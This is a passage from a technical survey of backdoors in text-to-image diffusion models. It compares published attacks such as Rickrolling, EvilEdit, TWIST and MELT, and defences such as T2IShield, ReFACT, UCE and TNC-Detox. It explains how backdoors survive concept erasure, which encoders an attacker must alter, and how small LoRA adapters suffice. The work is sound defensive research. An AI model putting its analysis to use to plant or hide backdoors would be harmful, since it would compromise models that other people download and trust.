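Zhai and colleagues also planted Rickrolling backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer with joint attention. NaviT2I reached an AUROC of 99.9% when the backdoor replaced the whole picture and 82.8% when it changed an attribute. It transfers easily because it needs only the layers' outputs, whatever kind of attention they use. UFID scored 48.3% and 54.5% in the same two cases. Zhai and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 reacts strongly to any change in the prompt, and UFID can't distinguish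 triggered prompts from clean ones if an added phrase changes the pictures from both.

They list T2IShield as not applicable because it needs the attention maps of a U-Net. This is true of the published program, but joint attention contains similar information. A detector can take the weights between image queries and text keys and rescale them so that they add up to 1 over the text tokens:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{m\in\text{text}} a_{im}}$$

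In the earlier example, adding two image tokens lowered the weight of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.348. The three text tokens had a combined weight of 0.524, and dividing by this sum gives 0.665 again. This works for any softmax, so a detector can get a U-Net-style attention map from every block. The sum could also be useful, since a trigger might make image positions attend more to the text as a whole.

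These maps are harder to interpret after the first block. By then the text vectors have exchanged information with each other and with the picture, so the map of the token "apple" may no longer show only where the apple is. Maps could grow similar without a backdoor, and T2IShield would need a new threshold in place of 2.5, probably one for each block. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses separate CLIP and T5 tokens for the same prompt. If an attacker has altered only one of the CLIP encoders, averaging the CLIP and T5 maps could hide a trace that is visible in the CLIP maps alone.

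DAA has a further problem because it relies on CLIP's end marker to summarize the prompt. FLUX.1 takes its token sequence from T5, whose attention isn't causal, so there is no particular reason for the last token to summarize the prompt. SET could scale the scores between image queries and text keys, but this would also change how much attention goes to the image tokens, and SET would have to relearn its model of normal responses.

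The pooled embedding from FLUX.1's CLIP encoder has no attention map, so a detector that relies on attention maps would detect at most the indirect effects of a backdoor in that encoder. NaviT2I might detect the backdoor from the layer outputs, although nobody seems to have tested this.

PixArt-α and Sana are easier cases because they keep ordinary cross-attention. T2IShield's tests could run on them once someone has set new thresholds.

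## Removing a backdoor from the weights

Removing a backdoor requires changing the model's weights. A detector that blocks suspicious prompts leaves the altered weights in place, so the backdoor still works for anyone who runs the model without the detector. How hard removal is depends mostly on whether the defender knows the trigger or has a clean copy of the model.

### Mapping the trigger to an empty prompt

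Once T2IShield has located a trigger, it treats the trigger as a concept to erase. A concept edit gives the trigger the representation of an empty prompt, so it should no longer affect the picture. Wang and colleagues tried two existing edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ReFACT, which changes the text encoder, and UCE, which changes the key and value matrices. They used eight triggers from Rickrolling and eight from VillanDiffusion, with 100 prompts for each.

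The table shows their average results for each attack. Similarity is measured by using CLIP to compare the images with those for the same prompts without the trigger, and higher is better.

| | No repair | UCE | ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, attack success rate | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Rickrolling, similarity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion, attack success rate | 98.5% | 41% | 1% |
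| VillanDiffusion, similarity | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

UCE stopped every Rickrolling trigger, but the images were hardly closer to what the user had asked for. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because meaningless characters are hard to represent in cross-attention. A simpler reason may be that a Rickrolling encoder loses most of the user's request before the U-Net receives anything. An edit in the U-Net can then suppress the target but cannot bring back the request. ReFACT changes the encoder itself, before the request is lost.

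ReFACT's success with VillanDiffusion is odder, because that backdoor is in the U-Net, which ReFACT doesn't modify. Presumably the edited encoder no longer produces the vectors that activate the backdoor. If so, the backdoor is still in the U-Net, and a user who restores the original encoder file would reactivate it.

The paper reports that the repair disables 99% of poisoned prompts, but this figure applies only to triggers that T2IShield has already located. The search can miss a trigger, especially one of several words. The defender needs to locate each trigger only once, because the edit then applies to every later prompt. If the search picks out a harmless word by mistake, the edit would erase that word from the model for every later prompt too.

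### Longer triggers and replaced objects

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, tested the same two edits on four other backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the attack success rate, with the FID on clean prompts in brackets. They computed FID against pictures from a clean model, not photographs. The last column shows their own method, TNC-Detox, which retrains the model (described below).

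| Backdoor | No repair | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% (39) | 0.5% (39) | 0.8% (129) | 0% (44) |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 100% (41) | 74.5% (41) | 0.1% (47) | 0% (47) |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% (36) | 37.3% (37) | 0.6% (112) | 4% (44) |
| DreamBooth personalisation | 92.9% (55) | 81.7% (55) | 91.4% (73) | 2% (35) |

ReFACT did almost no damage but worked only on the one-token trigger. UCE stopped three of the four backdoors but badly damaged clean pictures in two of those cases. A competitor ran these tests of both methods, though ReFACT's one-token result agrees with the T2IShield study.

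The EvilEdit backdoor made "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. Mapping that phrase to an empty prompt removes the zebra but doesn't restore the dog. Mapping it to plain "dog" would make more sense, because EvilEdit preserves the normal meaning of each word in its trigger. That wouldn't help against TWIST, where "dog" is itself the trigger and the altered encoder has no other word that reliably means a dog.

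### Putting clean weights back

The simplest way to repair a backdoored text encoder is to replace it with a verified copy of the original. This follows from how the models are built and doesn't require knowing the trigger. In Stable Diffusion 1, replacing the encoder file removes Rickrolling, TWIST and the sentence-structure backdoor, along with any damage they did to outputs for clean prompts. Repairing a Textual Inversion backdoor also requires removing the added vocabulary entry.

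Swapping the text encoder does not remove a backdoor in the U-Net or in the code that runs the encoder. It also makes the images worse if the model's maker trained the encoder and U-Net together for legitimate reasons, because the U-Net was then trained on vectors that the replacement encoder doesn't produce.

The same idea works for the U-Net if the download claims to be an unmodified release: the user can discard it and fetch the original. It is harder when the altered model also has a style or subject that the user wants to keep. A company that trained its own LoRA on top of a backdoored model can load that LoRA on the clean base model instead. If it trained all the weights and kept the file it first downloaded, it could compute

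$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{company}} - (W_{\text{download}} - W_{\text{original}})$$

This subtracts all of the uploader's changes, including any useful ones. The company would have to check the result, because its own training started from the altered weights.

Comparing a model with a clean reference can also show where someone has edited it. In *Erased but Not Forgotten: How Backdoors Compromise Concept Erasure*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) found that EvilEdit-style changes stood out in a statistical check of the weight matrices. Backdoors trained gradually, in the text encoder or across the U-Net, were harder to spot.

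### Retraining the response to the trigger

EvilEdit's backdoor survived fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, training is unlikely to change how the model responds to it. A defender who knows the trigger can include it in those prompts.

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, use the backdoored model as its own teacher. The teacher receives a clean prompt $c$, and the student, which starts as a copy of the same model, receives that prompt with the trigger added, $c'$. Training changes only the U-Net and minimises

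$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert \epsilon_T(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert M_n^T - M_n^\theta\rVert^2$$

where the superscript or subscript $T$ marks the teacher, $M_n$ is the cross-attention map of token $n$, and both terms are averages over all entries. The best results came with $\alpha = 0.5$. The trigger has no map in the teacher's run, so the researchers tried three substitutes: random noise, a blank map, and the map of a random word.

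They tested this on two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One adds a patch of pixels to the corner of the picture, and the other turns the whole picture black and white. People judged 100 pictures for each method.

| Method | Patch removed | Style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the trigger with negative guidance, as in ESD | 20% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with the original clean pictures | 97% | 81% |
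| Self-distillation without attention maps | 97% | 90% |
| With maps, random noise for the trigger | 100% | 85% |
| With maps, blank for the trigger | 98% | 93% |
| With maps, random word for the trigger | 45% | 76% |

The advertised 100% and 93% come from two different versions of the method. Matching the attention maps improved the result by at most three pictures in 100 over plain self-distillation, and using the wrong substitute map made the result much worse. Most of the benefit evidently comes from training the model to imitate its own clean behaviour. Fine-tuning on the original pictures worked about as well for the patch, but a defender rarely has those pictures.

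Self-distillation suits triggers that can be deleted from the prompt without changing the rest of the request. If the trigger is "beautiful cat", deleting it also removes the cat, so the teacher would need a different clean prompt. The student also learns to reproduce any damage the attack did to the teacher's outputs on clean prompts.

*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group, reports removing the pixel patch in every test. Despite the word "unlearning" in the title, the procedure it describes corrects the picture during generation. It compares the U-Net's internal features with and without the trigger, finds the affected regions, and blends the clean features into them. This requires knowing the trigger and having a clean version of the prompt, so a user could run the clean prompt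 instead.

TNC-Detox comes closest to distillation from a clean model, and it doesn't require locating the trigger:

1. It starts from one prompt that a detector has flagged. A language model writes 100 longer versions by adding details before or after the original wording, so the trigger stays in, whatever it is.
2. A reference model and the backdoored model each generate a picture for every version. The reference only has to behave normally on these prompts.
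3. The backdoored model trains on the pairs for 50 steps, which takes about three minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

If $z^{\text{ref}}_t$ and $z^{\text{bd}}_t$ are noisy latents of the two pictures, the loss is

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c') - \epsilon\rVert^2 + \lambda\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c'),\,\epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{bd}}_t,t,c')\big)$$

The first loss term trains the model to generate the reference picture for the triggered prompt. The second increases the difference between its predictions for the good and bad pictures. Training uses only the denoising steps where the detector detected unusual jumps in the predicted noise.

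Training with both terms cut the average attack success rate over the four backdoors from 85% to 1.5%. Without the second term, the rate was still 39%. Training on all denoising steps left it at 30%, but with 200 training steps instead of 50, that version reached 0.3% on the longer BadT2I trigger. Choosing the right denoising steps therefore mainly reduces the amount of training needed, and it also did slightly less harm to clean pictures.

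Wang, Gu and colleagues justify repairing a backdoored model, instead of replacing it, on the grounds that the provider wants to keep its own fine-tuning. Their main test doesn't measure whether that fine-tuning survives the repair, because the backdoored models were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the reference was clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, which a defender could have used directly. It would be more informative to repair a model with a valuable style of its own and see whether the style survives.

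### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Some defences try to recover the trigger from the model without waiting for someone to use it. The best known, Elijah and TERD, address triggers in the initial noise. In these attacks, the model learns to produce the target picture from noise that has a fixed pattern added to it. The pattern is an array of real numbers, so a program can start with a guess and adjust it by gradient descent until the model shows signs of the backdoor.

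*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of attacks and defences. Of its four defences, only T2IShield removes a backdoor from a text-to-image model. It classes Elijah as a repair for unconditional models, which generate pictures without a prompt, and TERD as a check for poisoned noise. Jha and colleagues likewise consider Elijah, TERD and a related method, Diff-Cleanse, unsuitable for triggers in the prompt.

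Text is harder to search because it consists of separate tokens. At 14 seconds per picture, as in T2IShield's tests, trying each of CLIP's 49,152 vocabulary entries once would take eight days. Trying all of the ordered pairs, of which there are about 2.4 billion, would take more than 1,000 years.

A program could search for a text vector instead of a word, as Textual Inversion does, but it would need some way to recognise a backdoor. In a model without prompts, a noise pattern that always produces the same picture is suspicious. But thousands of harmless prompts make a text-to-image model produce zebras, so a search for vectors that produce a zebra would probably find the one for "zebra".

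### Erasing the target instead

A defender who has seen the unwanted pictures but doesn't know the trigger might try to erase the concept they show. Braun, Grebe and colleagues tested whether a backdoor can survive this. (Their paper is not the similarly titled one on FLUX attacks mentioned earlier.) In their scenario, the attacker ties a trigger, a random string of letters, to a concept and publishes the model. A well-meaning third party then erases the concept by name.

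They planted the backdoor in four ways:

- in the training data, by fine-tuning for 100,000 steps with 1% mismatched pictures and captions
- in the text encoder, with the attribute version of Rickrolling
- in the key and value matrices, with an edit like EvilEdit's
- across all layers of the U-Net, with a LoRA trained to give the trigger the predictions that a frozen clean model gives for the concept.

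They then applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often the trigger still produced the erased concept. The object targets were the ten classes of a standard image collection, so a classifier guessing at random would be right about 10% of the time. The last column covers ten celebrities. Before erasure, this last kind of backdoor produced them in 92% of images.

| Erasure method | Objects: data | Objects: text encoder | Objects: keys and values | Objects: whole U-Net | Celebrities: whole U-Net |
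|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 84% | 10% | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| ESD | 48% | 9% | 38% | 71% | 55% |
| MACE | 65% | 13% | 74% | 74% | 49% |
| RECE | 93% | 12% | 6% | 94% | 80% |
| Receler | 39% | 12% | 12% | 35% | 19% |
| AdvUnlearn | 28% | 83% | 44% | 62% | 57% |

The erasures looked successful when tested only with the celebrity's name. After RECE, for instance, the name produced the celebrity's likeness in 9% of cases, but the trigger produced it in 80%.

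UCE's formula explains much of the pattern. Suppose the celebrity's name has the text vector $(1,0)$ and the trigger has $(0,1)$. The attacker has edited the value matrix so that both produce the same output, $f$, and UCE then moves the name's output towards a neutral output, $n$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the name's output becomes $0.09f + 0.91n$. The trigger's output is still $f$, because its vector has no overlap with the name's. If the overlap were 0.3, the trigger's output would move 27% of the way to $n$.

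A backdoor in the text encoder instead maps the trigger to something close to $(1,0)$, the name's own vector, so a U-Net edit that erases the name also erases the trigger. AdvUnlearn, which trains the encoder, leaves this backdoor largely intact. It changes the encoder's output for the name, but the encoder can still produce the old output for the trigger through other computations.

RECE catches the trigger in the key and value matrices, probably because it searches for remaining ways to produce the concept. But a backdoor spread over the whole U-Net also affects layers that RECE doesn't edit.

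Results also varied between tests in ways this account doesn't explain. MACE left the key-and-value backdoor working in 74% of cases for objects but in under 5% for celebrities.

Receler resisted backdoors best overall, but erasing one celebrity with it lowered recognition of other celebrities from 92% to 67%, even on a model without a backdoor. Stopping the erasure earlier would do less harm, but when the celebrity's name first stopped working, the trigger still succeeded about half the time.

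The researchers measured nudity by counting exposed body parts in pictures generated from 931 prompts. After erasure, the count averaged over the six methods was 72 for the clean model and 503 for the model with the whole-U-Net backdoor. That backdoor also survived erasure on FLUX.1, where it raised the count from 275 to 761 after ESD and from 245 to 702 after UCE.

In the same study, T2IShield's attention test separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of about 90% for the whole-U-Net celebrity backdoor. Once somebody uses the trigger, the defender may therefore be able to find it and remove that path as well.

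### When a backdoor counts as repaired

An attack success rate of zero only means the backdoor's target no longer appears. UCE reached zero on the Rickrolling triggers, but the resulting pictures had little to do with the prompt. T2IShield's similarity score detects that failure, but it covers only prompts that had contained the trigger.

The toy example from the section on closed-form edits shows what else can stay broken. The attack there moved $(1,0)$ almost to $(0,1)$, and the nearby vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ went to $(0.05, 1.35)$. Suppose a defender applies the same formula to send $(1,0)$ to an empty output, $(0,0)$. The new matrix is about

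$$\begin{pmatrix}0.01 & 0\\ 0.08 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The trigger now gives $(0.01, 0.08)$, so the backdoor no longer works. The nearby vector gives $(0.00, 0.85)$, so its second component is nearly right again, but its first is gone. If $(1,0)$ was "cat", a related word such as "kitten" would no longer produce a zebra, but it wouldn't properly produce a kitten either.

Chen and Zhu warn about this kind of lasting damage. Their objection also applies to TNC-Detox. Its FID on clean prompts was somewhat worse after repair for three of the four backdoors, but FID doesn't measure whether meanings near the trigger or target recovered.

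A fairer test would compare the repaired model with a clean one, from the same initial noise, on prompts close in meaning to the trigger or the target. For a backdoor that turns "beautiful cat" into a zebra, these would include prompts for kittens, beautiful dogs and horses. A user who never needs such pictures might accept a model that fails this test. Stopping the trigger is too low a standard for someone publishing a model as clean, since other people will use it for prompts the publisher didn't think to check.

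## How attack results differ between model versions

Researchers developed most of these attacks and repairs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, so the results may not carry over to models with other encoders and denoisers. Two groups have run the same attacks on version 1.5 and SDXL. In both sets of results, on SDXL, attacks on the text encoder work better than attacks on the U-Net, but the groups disagree completely about EvilEdit.

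### One substitution on several models

Li and colleagues used TWIST and three older attacks to make the word "dog" produce a cat in three versions of Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues, who mainly study Stable Diffusion 3, ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. They too replaced a dog with another object, apparently with a Cyrillic "о" in "dog" as the trigger. Their own method, MELT, trains LoRAs for the text encoders. The table gives the attack success rates.

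| Attack | Part changed | 1.5, Li | 2.1, Li | SDXL, Li | 1.5, Chen | SDXL, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | text encoder | 91% | 0% | 79% | 99% | 98% |
| TWIST | text encoder | 100% | 98% | 98% | – | – |
| MELT | text encoder | – | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| Personalisation | U-Net | 100% | 96% | 50% | 92% | 6% |
| EvilEdit | U-Net | 0% | 0% | 13% | 100% | 46% |

On SDXL, the attacks on the text encoder succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases and the attacks on the U-Net in 6% to 50%. SDXL's U-Net can still be backdoored, as SemBD does by training its key and value matrices. The older attacks may have run with settings made for version 1.5. Chen and colleagues list 860 million changed weights for personalisation and 19.3 million for EvilEdit on both models, but those numbers fit only version 1.5. SDXL's U-Net has about 2.6 billion weights, 340.8 million of them in the key and value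 matrices. Either the table repeats the version 1.5 numbers for SDXL, or the attacks changed only some of the weights they should have, which for EvilEdit would be about 6%.

SDXL also passes the pooled embedding to the U-Net by a route that EvilEdit doesn't change, so the U-Net still receives some information about the dog. Neither paper tests how much this matters.

The 0% for Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 2.1 looks like a failed run. Li and colleagues report a combined CLIP score, which is the sum of how well triggered images match the target and how well clean images match their prompts. Rickrolling lowered it from 31.71 to 28.29. FID on clean prompts hardly changed, so most of the loss probably comes from the triggered images. If so, those images look even less like cats than ordinary pictures of dogs do, whereas a model that resisted the attack would have kept drawing dogs. TWIST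 also alters the text encoder of version 2.1 and reached 98%. Guo and colleagues measured about 80% for Rickrolling in what seems to be a test on the same version.

The comparison across versions also seems to use fewer images than the paper's main test. All its success rates are whole percentages, which suggests 100 images per entry instead of 500. With 100 images, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. EvilEdit's rate for the same pair on version 1.5 is 2.2% in the main test and 0% in the comparison, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TWIST's rate is 93% in the main test and 100% in the comparison, which chance is unlikely to explain, so the prompts or the way of counting probably differed too.

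Li and colleagues also tested TWIST on FLUX.1, altering only T5, and the success rate was 95%. The pooled embedding from the unaltered CLIP encoder still represented a dog, but it evidently had too little influence to restore the dog in the image. FID rose by 3.27, from 29.48 to 32.75, compared with at most 1.14 on the Stable Diffusion models.

In another test, the target vector for TWIST came from a different encoder. The attacked encoder was Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIP ViT-L, which uses vectors of 768 numbers, and the clean teacher was a ViT-H model, which uses vectors of 1,024. A small trainable layer converted between the two sizes, and the success rate was still 98%. The attack therefore doesn't need a teacher with the same architecture, though an attacker can always get one for a public model.

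TWIST's results come from a single group. Chen and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its code is not public.

### Why EvilEdit scores anywhere from 0% to 100%

Other groups have tested EvilEdit too, and most of their results lie between these extremes.

| Test | Model | Trigger and target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, EvilEdit | 1.5 | "beautiful cat" → zebra | 100% |
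| Chen and colleagues, MELT | 1.5 | dog → another object | 100% |
| | SDXL | dog → another object | 46% |
| Guo and colleagues, REDEditing | apparently 2.1 | "cat" → zebra | 82% |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues, TNC-Detox | 1.4 | "beautiful dog" → zebra | 46.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, BackdoorDM | 1.5 | dog → cat | 37.1% or 61.1% |
| Li and colleagues, TWIST | 1.5 | "elephant" → zebra | 25.4% |
| | 1.5 | "cake" → pizza | 20.6% |
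| | 1.5 | "car" → cow | 2.8% |
| | 1.5 | "dog" → cat | 2.2% |

The two numbers for BackdoorDM come from different evaluation methods. An image classifier trained on ImageNet found the target in 37.1% of cases, while GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, found it in 61.1%. Lin and colleagues criticise ImageNet classifiers because their labels are often more specific than the targets. ImageNet has labels for several kinds of cat but none for cats in general, and it has "ox" but not "cow". It does have "zebra" and "pizza", the two targets on which EvilEdit did better in Li and colleagues' test.

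The classifier can't be the main cause, though, because it found cats in 87% of Rickrolling's images and 93% of TWIST's. CLIP scores also suggest that EvilEdit moved the pictures a little towards cats, but much less than TWIST did. Measured against "cat", the clean model's pictures of dogs scored 15.29, EvilEdit's triggered pictures 17.47 and TWIST's 22.69.

Differences in the prompts are a more plausible cause. Wang and colleagues measured their 100% with a single template, "a photo of a" followed by the trigger, while Li and colleagues used 50 templates, including "a montage of" and "a layout of". EvilEdit calculates its edit from the trigger alone, but in CLIP the vector for "dog" also depends on the words before it. The backdoor weakens as that vector becomes less similar to the one used for the edit. The end marker's vector should vary even more between templates. The PEPPER study supports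 this explanation, since EvilEdit worked there on short prompts but failed on longer captions. Wang and colleagues say the backdoor works wherever the trigger appears in a prompt, but they support this only with example pictures.

An unsuitable $\lambda$ could also weaken the edit. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the length of the text vectors, so a value that works for one text encoder may be too large for another. This could matter on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. It is a less likely explanation for version 1.5, where Wang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and found the success rate fairly stable when they varied it. Li and colleagues don't report their value.

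The kind of trigger might also matter. Li and colleagues used everyday nouns, while Wang and colleagues used phrases such as "beautiful cat" and "mb pen". Nothing in the formula suggests that a single noun should be harder to use as a trigger. If anything, it should be easier, because EvilEdit then has no whitelist to protect. Guo and colleagues reached 82% with the single word "cat". Wang and colleagues also tied "cat" alone to "gun" in one experiment. They report no success rate for it, but in a plot of the image features, the triggered images fall among the images of guns.

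No one has tested these explanations directly. Running the published EvilEdit code on "dog" and on "beautiful cat", with both sets of prompts, would distinguish between most of them. The results so far suggest that EvilEdit is reliable for some combinations of trigger, target and prompt and weak for others. The 0% result is therefore not evidence that Stable Diffusion is safe from closed-form edits, and the 100% result overstates what an attacker can expect from a new trigger.

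### Nine attacks in one benchmark

Lin and colleagues built BackdoorDM, a benchmark of nine attacks, so that researchers could compare attacks under the same conditions. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and InviBackdoor target models that generate images without a prompt. BadT2I, Rickrolling, personalisation, EvilEdit and BiBadDiff target models that use prompts, and VillanDiffusion has versions for both. The benchmark tests all the text-to-image attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so researchers can use it to compare attacks but not model versions.

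It describes all nine attacks with one loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{text}} + \beta L_{\text{noise}} + \gamma L_{\text{utility}}$$

The first two terms measure how far the model is from producing the target when the trigger is in the prompt or in the initial noise. The third measures how much the model has changed on clean inputs. The weights show where the attacks differ:

| Attack | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
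|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| BadT2I | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| EvilEdit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BadDiffusion, TrojDiff | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Two tests of the "same" attack may also give different results because they weight its losses differently. BackdoorDM gives Rickrolling's backdoor loss a tenth of the weight of its utility loss. Chen and colleagues use the same two losses for Stable Diffusion 3 but set the ratio to 0.9 by default.

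The benchmark sorts targets into five types: a fixed picture, a patch added to the picture, a replaced object, an added style and an added object. Earlier papers had not used the last type, so Lin and colleagues adapted EvilEdit and BadT2I to it.

GPT-4o checks for most of these targets by answering questions about each picture. For a black-and-white backdoor, for example, it answers whether the picture is a black-and-white photo. It also answers questions about the rest of the prompt, such as whether there is a cat, whether the cat is furry and whether it is in a suitcase. The preservation success rate is the share of these other details that appear in a triggered picture. An attack that replaces a dog with a cat but loses the beach from the prompt would have a high attack success rate and a lower preservation success rate. Most attack papers don't measure preservation.

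A shared protocol removes some of the differences between papers, but the ranking of attacks still depends on the judge. For EvilEdit, changing only the judge moved the success rate by 24 percentage points, more than the gap between many pairs of attacks in other studies. Lin and colleagues also object to BadT2I's use of a separately trained classifier for each target, which they consider slow and inflexible. Chen and colleagues returned to that approach a year later for objects and styles.

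### Which encoders an attacker has to alter in Stable Diffusion 3

In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an attacker can alter seven different sets of the encoders CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5: any one of them, any two, or all three. Chen and colleagues trained a backdoored version of each encoder separately, using Rickrolling's method. They then generated images with all seven sets and left the remaining encoders clean. The trigger was a Cyrillic "о" in one word of the prompt, and the attacks had four kinds of target:

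- The whole prompt gives way to a fixed scene, such as a white teapot or a soldier fighting in a war.
- One object replaces another, so that a dog becomes a cat, a bird, a cup, a banana or a pair of sunglasses.
- The picture takes on a style, such as pixel art or a pencil sketch.
- An action changes from "pointing" to holding, touching or kissing.

The next table shows the smallest set of encoders for which an attack did as well as an attack on all three. The last two columns are for MELT, which trains LoRAs for the same set.

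| Target | Smallest effective set | Success with this set | Success with all three | MELT success | Weights MELT trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99% | 11.40M |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 99% | 6.32M |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 8.06M |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 76% | 77% | 8.06M |

Altering any single encoder was not enough to replace the whole prompt. Altering both CLIP encoders succeeded in 70% of cases, and altering T5 as well raised this to 98%. Altering T5 and either CLIP encoder also worked well, but not as well as altering all three.

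The pattern makes sense if attack success depends on how much of the original prompt the clean encoders still pass on. To replace a whole scene, the attacker has to override the entire prompt, which any clean encoder still passes on. Adding a style usually doesn't conflict with the prompt, and replacing an object only requires overriding one word.

The choice of trigger may have made the attack easier in that last case. The word "dоg" with a Cyrillic letter looks like "dog" to a reader, but CLIP-L and T5 split it into different tokens and may not recognise it. Their outputs would then do little to counteract CLIP-G's. With the ordinary word "dog" as the trigger, as in TWIST, both clean encoders would represent a dog, and altering CLIP-G alone might fail. Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

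The test prompts for objects and actions, which ChatGPT wrote, were also short and simple, such as "a dog on the sofa". Esser and colleagues found that T5 matters mainly for very detailed prompts, so a clean T5 might offer more protection for those.

For the other two targets, whole prompts and styles, the test used 50 captions from MS-COCO. If each caption gave one image, a rate of 70% for a single target would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Averaging over several targets narrows this margin, and the gap between 70% and 98% is too wide to be sampling error. Smaller differences, such as 97.8% against 99%, mean very little.

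Chen and colleagues conclude from the 76% success rate for actions that actions are harder to manipulate than objects or styles, partly because the denoiser also shapes how people and animals interact. But the attack may not be responsible for the failures. After an attack on all three encoders, the CLIP score between the triggered pictures and the target prompt was 23.19, compared with 23.18 for the clean model. The clean score makes sense only if the clean model received the target prompt directly. If so, the attacked model drew "a boy kissing a dog" about as well as the clean model did when asked for it openly. In the other 24% of cases, Stable Diffusion 3 may have been unable to draw the action properly, or the judge, a model that answers questions about pictures, may have failed to recognise it. Giving the clean model the target prompts and counting its successes would settle whether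 the attack is responsible.

Altering T5 slightly reduced image quality. The table shows FID on clean prompts for all seven sets. The clean model's FID is 24.46.

| Altered encoders | Whole prompt | Object | Style | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 24.59 | 24.62 | 24.47 | 24.34 |
| CLIP-G | 25.38 | 24.82 | 24.66 | 24.83 |
| T5 | 25.61 | 25.31 | 25.12 | 25.02 |
| CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 25.15 | 24.51 | 24.72 | 24.54 |
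| CLIP-L and T5 | 25.93 | 25.19 | 24.92 | 24.90 |
| CLIP-G and T5 | 26.04 | 25.45 | 25.12 | 25.10 |
| All three | 25.99 | 25.08 | 25.00 | 25.10 |

For every target, each set that includes T5 has a higher FID than any set without it. The differences are too small for a user to notice, but they are in the same direction as the larger increase that Li and colleagues saw when they edited T5 in FLUX.1. An attacker who can reach the target through CLIP alone therefore has a reason to leave T5 unchanged.

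### Small adapters for large encoders

The three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 have about 5.6 billion weights, and retraining all three takes far more memory than retraining the single encoder of version 1.5. MELT avoids this by freezing the encoders' weights and training LoRAs in their attention and feed-forward layers. As the table above shows, this worked about as well as full training for every target, while training at most 0.2% as many weights.

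Adapter size doesn't grow with encoder size. Subtracting the adapter weights used to attack both CLIP encoders from those used to attack all three encoders leaves about 3.3 million for T5, or 0.07% of T5's size. This is about half as many as CLIP-G's adapter has, although T5 is almost seven times as large as CLIP-G. At two bytes per weight, the adapters for all three encoders would total about 23 MB. The attacker still has to run the large encoder during training, but the encoder's size alone offers little protection.

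Chen and colleagues also tested MELT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, using one target of each kind except actions. A table in their appendix compares MELT with Rickrolling, which retrains the whole text encoder, or both encoders in SDXL.

| Target | 1.5, Rickrolling | 1.5, MELT | SDXL, Rickrolling | SDXL, MELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 98% | 98% | 90.38% | 94.23% |
| Object | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
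| Style | 98.08% | 97.15% | 100% | 100% |

The largest gap, for whole prompts on SDXL, is probably only two images, since 90.38% and 94.23% are 47 and 49 out of 52. MELT's advantage is therefore that it needs fewer resources, rather than a higher success rate.

### Image quality across versions

The three groups in the next table all computed FID with 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, but their results for unmodified models are far apart.

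| Clean model | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.16 | 23.80 | 19.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | – | 27.36 | – |
| SDXL | – | 83.11 | 18.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | – | – | 24.46 |
| FLUX.1 | – | 29.48 | – |

Li and colleagues report a value for SDXL more than four times as high as the one Chen and colleagues report. Image size is a likely reason, because SDXL's developers trained it for images of about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and it does poorly at 512 by 512. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues don't state the size they used.

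Whatever the cause, such a poor baseline makes the SDXL comparison hard to use. If the clean model's pictures were already bad, the rise of only 0.30 in FID that Li and colleagues point to for TWIST doesn't show that the attack would leave good pictures intact. In the same test, the personalisation backdoor lowered FID from 83.11 to 64.86, which would mean that it greatly improved the model. More likely, the fine-tuning partly adapted SDXL to the test's unusual settings.

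FID also can't rank the models themselves. By these numbers, Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be better than FLUX.1, a far more capable model. Newer models may produce cleaner or more stylised pictures that look less like the photographs in MS-COCO.

### Which models researchers have tested

The table below lists the model versions on which researchers have tested the main attacks and defences. An empty cell doesn't rule out a test published elsewhere.

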